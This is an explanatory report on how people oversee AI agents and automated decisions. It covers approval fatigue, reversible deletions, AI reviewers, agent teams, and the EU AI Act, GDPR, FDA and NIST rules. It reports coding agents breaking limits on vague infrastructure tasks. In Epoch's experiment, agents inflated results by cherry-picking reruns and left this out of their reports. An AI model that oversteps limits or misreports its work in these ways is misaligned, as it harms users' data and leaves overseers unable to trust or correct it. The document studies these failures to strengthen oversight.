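Just before the real deletion, someone confirms how many records will be deleted, that a backup exists and which database is named. The name is worth checking even if the command is right. Playtech's *O singură propoziție a schimbat comportamentul Claude Code* describes the risk of running a correct delete command on the wrong server. It reports tests in which three coding agents handled 2,208 infrastructure requests with important details missing, and between 55.8% and 67.8% of the runs broke at least one limit. Warnings about the consequences did not significantly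 reduce how often the agents went ahead when the target was unclear. The requests were vague by design, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work, but they are a good reason to show the reviewer the target as well as the command.

Checking the finished database can confirm that 196,000 records remain. But if the check reveals a mistake, restoring the whole backup would also erase every order placed since it was made.

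The shop could avoid much of this by having the agent hide the duplicates for 30 days before deleting them. Suppose a check costs $20, catches 70% of errors and never blocks a correct deletion. If a wrong permanent deletion costs $100,000, the check is worth running when the chance of error is above about 0.03%. If the records are only hidden and restoring them costs $500, that threshold rises to 5.7%. Making the action reversible may therefore be worth more than adding another reviewer.

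Some models can also learn to ask before certain actions. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-5.6*, a review of OpenAI's system card for the model, concludes that OpenAI is good at training models to check before taking particular actions, and notes that the list of actions can be customised. But Mowshowitz also thought the model was appreciably worse than its predecessor at avoiding accidentally destroying data.

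### How people supervise agents

The best data on supervision come from software development, which accounts for nearly half of agents' tool use through Anthropic's public interface. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with the company's models, including those through its coding agent, Claude Code. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* gives the main figures.

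| Claude Code users | Sessions with every action approved automatically | Work steps that users interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| New | about 20% | about 5% |
| Experienced (roughly 750 sessions for the first figure) | over 40% | about 9% |

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop approving each action and step in when something needs correcting. That is plausible, but people who trusted the agent from the start may also have been more likely to keep using it for 750 sessions. We also can't tell from the figures whether users interrupted the steps that were going wrong. Watching is also getting harder, as the longest one in a thousand work steps grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

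Users who review each action approve nearly all of them. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a 93% approval rate and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August the rate was 97%. However, a high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention, because most actions are probably harmless and a careful reviewer would approve those too.

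An experiment by Anthropic provides better evidence. An outside firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, and partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic also ran the same commands through an automated check, which blocked 937 of them (89.0%). The testers caught only six that the check missed, so using both would have raised the catch rate to 89.6%.

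This was a company's test of its own product, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose and may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. The comparison also covered only dangerous commands, so it didn't measure how often the automated check would block safe ones. Even so, the gap is so large that an "approve" button alone seems a weak safeguard. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

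People seem to engage more with plans than with individual actions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of its actions. Some of those rejections may just reflect a preference for another approach, but the difference suggests that a few substantial reviews work better than hundreds of small ones.

Reviewers of a plan can still defer too much. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code. They had to make decisions that often have more than one reasonable answer, and 86% of the time they chose the option that the researchers had randomly assigned the agent to favour. Since the assignment was random, the agent can't have persuaded them simply by having better judgment. The analysts' choices were not necessarily mistakes, but an employer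 would have been wrong to assume they were independent expert decisions.

### Why the agent's own report is weak evidence

An overseer who doesn't follow an agent's work may rely on its final report. The research group Epoch AI described an experiment in which such reports were misleading (Owen and Bye, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, October 2026). Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a method for improving a trained language model. Epoch compared their results with a recent human method that neither model had seen.

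Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much its method slowed training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reported inflated results, which they got by repeating nearly identical training runs. Scores vary randomly between runs, so picking the best of many can make a useless method look useful. If the standard deviation is one point, for example, the best of ten runs will average about 1.5 points above the true mean.

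In its working notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its report mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol's report didn't mention reruns at all. Both reports also overstated how original their methods were. Owen and Bye say the problem was what the reports left out, rather than direct untruths. Such omissions are particularly awkward for an overseer, who can't question a rerun without knowing it happened. In the end, Epoch's staff had to check every result.

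It is unclear how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion, and newer models may behave differently. But OpenAI found that its November models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles, which suggests that the problem persists.

An agent's report can also mislead when it leaves nothing out, because it can repeat the mistake that spoiled the work. If the agent wrongly treats a shared email address as proof that two records are duplicates, its report will describe all 4,000 deletions as correct.

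### Stronger evidence

Better evidence comes from outside the agent. The software that runs an agent can log every command and its result, which would have revealed the reruns in Epoch's experiment. Nobody will read thousands of lines closely, but an overseer can search the log for a few important facts, such as how many training runs took place or how many records the agent deleted.

Someone can also try to reproduce the result. If an engineer repeats a training run with fresh random numbers and the improvement disappears, the improvement was probably luck. A colleague can check the customer database by running the agreed rule on the backup and comparing the result with the live version.

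Tests are often the easiest evidence to use, especially when a person writes them before the agent starts. Tests that the agent writes may share its misunderstanding. For example, if an agent mistakes couples who share an email address for duplicate records and deletes one person from each couple, its test that no two records have the same email address will still pass. People's tests can be wrong as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a popular coding benchmark, are broken.

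Even an imperfect independent test can be much more informative than an agent's own report. Suppose an agent succeeds on 46% of tasks, and reports success after 99% of its successes and 60% of its failures. A report of success then raises the probability that it succeeded from 46% to only 58%. If 95% of good results and 10% of bad ones pass an independent test, a pass raises the probability from 46% to 89%.

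### Can another AI do the review?

Agents produce work faster than people can check it, so organisations increasingly have other AI systems review it. The automated check in Anthropic's experiment worked well on clearly dangerous commands, but judging whether a plan is good is harder because the reviewer has no simple rule to apply.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgment with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers rated the proposals, discussed their disagreements with a partner and revised their ratings. The test included only pairs whose ratings clearly differed and whose raters were highly confident. The best model in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for random guessing.

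With only 92 pairs, the model's figure has a margin of about 10 percentage points either way, so the model may have done little better than chance. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs of proposals written for different research questions. The human figure is also approximate. Few researchers had rated both proposals in every pair, so Baig and colleagues drew a rating for each proposal from people outside the original discussion and compared the two. Agreement was 83% on the 50 pairs where one such person had rated both.

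A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the model used little computation and couldn't search the web. Both might do better with more effort. For now, the results give an overseer little reason to let a model decide alone which research plan to fund.

A second AI is also less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the first. This can easily happen when both are copies of one model, but different models may also share mistakes because they learned from similar text or are working from the same ambiguous instructions. Suppose an agent gets 10% of tasks wrong and an AI reviewer catches 80% of those errors, leaving errors in 2% of tasks. If half of the errors come from a misunderstanding that the reviewer shares, and it catches none of those but 80% of the rest, errors remain in 6% of tasks. Adding another reviewer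 with the same misunderstanding lowers this only to 5.2%.

Models may make the same errors because they share a tendency to approve. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,099 machine-learning research proposals, reconstructed from conference submissions, along with the original reviewers' soundness scores, and found a persistent optimism bias in current models. If several models lean towards approval, their agreement that a plan is sound is weaker evidence than it seems. To make shared errors less likely, an organisation can use a model from another developer and give it the original request and files instead of the first agent's summary. A test that doesn't involve a language model is better still where one exists.

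A review may not change the outcome even when it finds the right problems. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* describes agents that spent up to six days on questions from unpublished research papers and had AI tools review their drafts. The tools raised many of the same objections as the human experts who reviewed the work later, but the agents largely failed to fix the problems. They gave too much weight to the most lenient tool and cited its verdict in their final reports. The experts rejected both of the agents' papers. An organisation that uses AI review should therefore decide who has to act on an objection, and shouldn't leave that to the agent whose work is under review.

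Responsibility can also get lost within a team of agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, both had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a target for catching cases and a limit on costs, and no program could meet both.

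With Claude Mythos Preview, programs from teams of agents caught a share of sepsis cases about 59 percentage points lower than programs from single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, about 3 points. Good results from a single agent are therefore a poor guide to how a team of the same agents will do.

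In the sepsis task, the teams were less likely to run the complete program on real data, to discover that it missed patients, and to fix the problem once they found it. These three differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but for much less of it in the news task. Each agent tended to work only on its own part, as its instructions implied, and none took charge of the whole program.

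Adding other programmers, specialists or the manager as reviewers did not reliably help, even when their instructions emphasised safety. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety, with authority to change any file, and to have the manager write a shared safety specification. This brought the teams up to the level of single agents in the sepsis task. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, on tasks where more safety always meant less of something else, so other teams may behave differently.

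The shop could apply the same idea by making one agent responsible for running the whole deletion on a copy and checking that the customers who should remain are still there. That agent might also treat people who share an email address as one person, so someone who knows the customers should choose which records it checks for.

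## What do laws and regulators require?

An organisation can often decide how much evidence to collect about a system and how many outputs to review, but the law limits that choice for some uses. The most detailed duties are in the European Union's AI Act, whose main requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems for recruitment and credit scoring, as well as AI in products such as medical devices. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer.

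### The chain of duties in the AI Act

The chain starts with the provider's instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* page lists what they must contain, and much of it matches the scope statement for the retinal program.

| Scope statement | Closest item in the provider's instructions |
|---|---|
| Task | The intended purpose |
| Population | Performance for specific groups, "when appropriate" |
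| Input type and quality | Specifications for the input data, "when appropriate" |
| Equipment and setting | Known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect accuracy |
| Users | The human oversight measures |
| Software version | Changes planned at the time of the first assessment, and maintenance such as updates |
| Exclusions | Circumstances that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights |

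The instructions must also state the accuracy that the provider has tested and that users can expect. Article 13 sets no minimum accuracy or number of test cases. A provider could report an average accuracy of 94% and leave out the figure for a group on which the system performs badly, if it can argue that a separate figure was not "appropriate".

Under Article 14(4), set out on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables overseers to do five things. The examples are for a system that screens CVs for payroll experience.

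| What overseers must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly | The recruiter knows that nobody has validated the system on scanned CVs |
| Remain aware of automation bias | The recruiter knows that people tend to accept a "no" too easily |
| Interpret the output correctly | The recruiter knows that "no" means the CV doesn't show the experience, not that the applicant lacks it |
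| Disregard, override or reverse an output, or not use the system at all | The recruiter can invite the applicant anyway |
| Intervene or stop the system safely | The recruiter can halt all rejections before any letters go out |

Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to review every output. But for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each person catches 70% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, about 9% of false matches will get past both. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

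According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must take measures to ensure they use the system as instructed, and must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they control the input data, they must make sure it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. They must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend it if they have reason to think that even correct use may create a serious risk.

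The Act therefore makes staying within a system's stated scope close to a legal duty. A clinic that runs the retinal program on a 12-year-old when the instructions cover only adults is not using it as instructed. But the Act mostly leaves the provider and deployer to decide whether to act on an output directly or review it first, and they must choose measures that fit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context.

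An organisation can't escape these duties by adding a reviewer. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the Commission's draft guidelines, under which human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reads the draft a little less strictly. It says the classification depends on how much the system actually influences employment decisions, and that having a human formally decide won't necessarily change it.

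An employer may also be a provider. Data Protection Report lists creating an agent for a high-risk purpose, such as sifting CVs, as one of the steps that can give a company a provider's duties. An employer that buys finished screening software is normally a deployer and can ask the seller for instructions. But an employer that writes its own screening prompt for a general-purpose model may have to produce the legally required instructions itself, starting with the results of its local test on 200 CVs.

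### When the duties start, and what is still missing

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, moved the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as CV screening, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. Parliament and the Council said they delayed the rules mainly because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates are fixed even if the standards are late again.

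If a type of system went on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk duties apply to it only once its design changes significantly, though the rule is stricter for systems that public authorities use. An employer that buys established screening software in 2028 might therefore never receive the instructions that Article 13 describes, and would have to ask for the same information in the contract.

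The easiest way for providers to show compliance will be to follow a harmonised standard, a technical document that the Commission has listed in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities will assume that a provider who follows one meets the duties it covers, which is called a "presumption of conformity". Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported on 2 December that the Commission had listed the first such standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, which covers quality management but not oversight.

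The draft standard for human oversight is now prEN 18229-3. In February, VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) still described EN 18229-1 as the future standard for logging, transparency and human oversight. By May, the draft of Part 1 in CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) covered only logging, and transparency had moved to Part 2. DIN, the German standards body, published the human oversight draft on 7 August and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

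The draft has sections on how quickly a person must react, what to do when nobody could react in time, overloaded overseers, and testing for automation bias. It sorts oversight into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring, which suggests its drafters do not expect a person to check each output before it is used.

The final text could come fairly soon because CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards organisations, decided that AI standards could skip the formal vote if the public enquiry goes well. Comments from the enquiry are then held over for the next version, so the first version may contain faults that somebody has already pointed out. In November the European Ombudsman called for more openness in how these standards are made (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

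The European Commission's own guidance is also incomplete. On 19 May it published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which help companies work out whether their systems are high-risk. Legal 500 still called them a draft in mid-November. The Commission plans to follow them with guidelines on how to meet the resulting duties, according to its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026). In the meantime, companies can use national advice such as the *Human oversight guideline* (2025) from AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor.

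### Two flawed assumptions about oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) examines what tends to go wrong when people oversee automated decisions, and lists common assumptions that the EDPS considers flawed. Two of these assumptions are about the systems themselves, and both matter for an overseer who has to judge a single output.

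The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) accepts that designers have to make assumptions about where people will use a system, but warns against relying on those conditions to hold. It gives the example of a Tesla on Autopilot that in 2016 failed to detect a white truck crossing the road against a bright sky, leading to a fatal crash. The EDPS argues that telling the human about such limits is not enough, and that systems also need safeguards that stop them from operating beyond their intended function.

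A check of the operational design domain (ODD) can provide part of that safeguard. For example, it could keep a car from using the system on the wrong type of road. It probably would not have stopped the car before it reached the white truck, because a bright day on a highway is an ordinary condition.

The other assumption is that a system will hand control to a person when a case is unusual. A system can detect that its output is very uncertain and still carry on if nobody has built a way for it to stop. The EDPS suggests that a program assessing welfare claims should alert an official when, for example, a claimant's income records conflict with the income they declared. Without such an alert, the program will process the claim like any other, and the official may never learn that it was unusual.

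Evidence from earlier sections supports the EDPS on this point and suggests that the problem extends beyond unusual cases. The three monitors in the runway experiment missed about half of the model's errors, and a system that handed over every unusual case would still make errors on ordinary ones. A handover can also fail because nobody is free to take it, as in the San Francisco power cut. The EDPS cites the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 while its safety driver was watching a television programme.

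The EDPS wants systems to show confidence scores and a rationale for each decision, but neither helped significantly on average in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The EDPS also warns that a neat explanation can make a flawed output more convincing.

### When a reviewed decision still counts as automated

Data protection law already applies, and it can treat a decision as automated even if a person signed it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refused loan or a rejected job application can qualify. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent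 exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

Under guidance that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, an organisation can't avoid the rules on "solely" automated decisions by having an employee approve each output with a click. For human involvement to count, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

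The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender had refused someone a loan, and the applicant asked SCHUFA for details of the score. SCHUFA replied that it only supplied information and that the lenders made the decisions. The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding about the contract. Otherwise the applicant could be left without an explanation, because the lender would not know how the score worked and SCHUFA would not have to disclose it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time.

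In the CV example, this means the model's "no" could count as the decision even if a recruiter sends the rejection. The court did not say how closely a person has to follow an output before they draw strongly on it. A high rate of agreement won't settle this either, because the model is usually right and a careful recruiter would also agree with it often. Better evidence would be whether the recruiter opened the CVs, how long they spent on them and whether they caught planted errors.

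Formal authority to override a system can also have little effect in practice. The EDPS describes a Polish system that sorted unemployed people into three groups, and the grouping determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. The EDPS recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were operating autonomously when staff rely heavily on its recommendations. This seems prudent after the SCHUFA judgment, although the EDPS paper offers no legal interpretation.

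An automated decision can be lawful. If the recruiter's review adds nothing, the employer may do better to admit that the decision is automated, check that an exception applies and give rejected applicants a real appeal. The wording of Article 22 may change. The Commission proposed amendments in November 2025, and Arthur Cox reports that the Council has agreed its position on simplifying the EU's digital rules, including those on data protection.

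### Clinical software and voluntary guidance in the United States

In the EU, a high-risk AI system remains high-risk even if a human reviewer is added. In the United States, medical software can be exempt from device regulation if a clinician has the chance to review its advice. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026, explains how the agency applies the four conditions that Congress set for this exemption in 2016.

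1. The software does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

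Software has to meet all four criteria. The retinal program fails the first because it analyses photographs, so it remains a device no matter how carefully a doctor checks it. Software that advises patients directly fails the third.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by explaining in plain language what the software is for, which patients and users it suits, what inputs it needs, how it reaches its recommendations and what evidence supports it. The software should also flag missing or unusual data about the current patient. Suppose a program recommends a lower dose of a drug. The doctor can check the reasoning if the program displays the patient's kidney test and the relevant paragraph of a guideline, but not if it displays only "reduce dose, 93%".

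Urgency can prevent that review. If a program warns a nurse that a patient may be developing sepsis and needs treatment within minutes, the nurse may have no time to examine the program's reasons before acting, even if it lists them all. The FDA takes this into account, so such a program would probably remain a regulated device. Staff in a clinic may have time to review the same text that staff in an emergency department can't.

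The FDA used to expect software to give a list of options. Under the new version, it does not intend to enforce device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Developers therefore don't have to invent alternatives, but a single answer may anchor the clinician more strongly than a list would.

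A larger weakness is that the fourth condition depends on what clinicians can review, whether or not they review it. EASA is stricter in aviation, where a tool can skip qualification only if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study had the patients' files and still did worse when they saw unreliable predictions. The FDA's condition is a reasonable way to identify software whose reasoning is hidden, but meeting it is weak evidence that clinicians will catch errors.

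Outside medicine, the best-known American guidance is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which is voluntary. Under Measure 2.5, organisations should show that a system is valid and reliable, and document the limits on how well it generalises beyond the conditions in which they developed it. Under other provisions, they should document the system's "knowledge limits" and how people will use and oversee its outputs, and show that the system can fail safely if someone uses it beyond those limits.

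A company could use one scope statement for both NIST's provisions and Article 13. NIST's wording leaves a gap, though, because the conditions of development may be broader than the conditions of testing. If a developer trains a program on photographs from five cameras but tests it on photographs from only one, the test results are evidence for that camera alone, so the scope statement should list the training and testing cameras separately.

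### Can anyone test whether oversight works?

An inspector can check that a scope statement exists by reading it, but checking whether an overseer can notice a wrong output is much harder. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) argue in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that Article 14 lacks easily testable standards. It is unclear, for example, how an inspector would establish that a recruiter "remains aware" of automation bias or understands the system well enough. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, virtually any arrangement could count as compliant, and a company could justify whatever it did after the fact.

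There are two ways to test human oversight. With a checklist, an auditor confirms, for example, that the overseer has been trained and warned about automation bias, and that the system has a stop button. This is cheap, but a recruiter who approves every output could still pass. In an empirical test, overseers work with the system for a set time while researchers measure whether they notice wrong outputs, step in when necessary and correct the errors. Researchers can also compare several designs to see which helps overseers most.

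An empirical test can require a lot of data. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its program makes doctors less accurate on the cases the program gets wrong. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, accuracy fell from 66% to 56%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level, the hospital would need about 370 judgments with the program and 370 without it. For a drop from 70% to 50%, about 90 of each would be enough. The hospital would need more if the same few doctors made all the judgments, because one doctor's answers tend to resemble each other. A company with two recruiters could not collect this much data, though a large hospital group could.

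Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that a regulator cannot verify an overseer's capability any better than a customer can. Regulators can observe that a company assigned and trained someone, but Bauer considers this a poor substitute for verifying capability. Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, instead favors contracts in which a provider promises to pay if its human backup fails. The promised payment has to exceed the loss because the customer can't always prove the failure. If the loss is $2,000 and customers can prove half of the failures, the provider must promise $4,000 for customers to be fully compensated on average. Courts in some countries may refuse to enforce more than the actual loss, so the payment may be too small to show that the backup works.

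Bauer's claim about regulators seems too strong. An inspector can measure part of an overseer's capability, which a training certificate doesn't show, by planting errors and counting how many the overseer catches. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes regularly planting anomalies, recording how often staff override the system, and testing how they decide without it. It also suggests auditing a sample of decisions, for example 10%, including both positive and negative outcomes. The EDPS wrote the checklist for EU institutions to assess themselves, not as a formal test of compliance, but a regulator could ask for the same figures. Planted errors work less well for fairness, because people disagree about which outputs are unfair.

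There are good reasons to keep the law itself flexible. Langer and colleagues point out that a person supervising a vehicle needs to stay alert for hours, while a person supervising a hiring system may need training in ethical reasoning. No single list of skills would suit both. Requiring people to decide every case would also have lowered accuracy in the fact-checking experiment, where the AI did better alone on the statements it was confident about. Strict tests would burden small companies most, although Langer and colleagues note that vague rules also burden them, because they can't afford specialists to interpret the rules.

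These reasons support flexibility about how an organisation oversees its system, but they are much weaker as reasons to accept oversight without evidence that it works. Langer and colleagues suggest adding an empirical test when a checklist gives unclear results. But a checklist can give a clear result even when the reviewer catches no errors, so it would be better to decide whether to test based on how much harm an error could do. For a system that recommends cancer treatment, the provider could run one large experiment with typical users, and each hospital could then plant errors to check that its own staff do about as well. For a system that sorts job applications into folders, a checklist may be enough.
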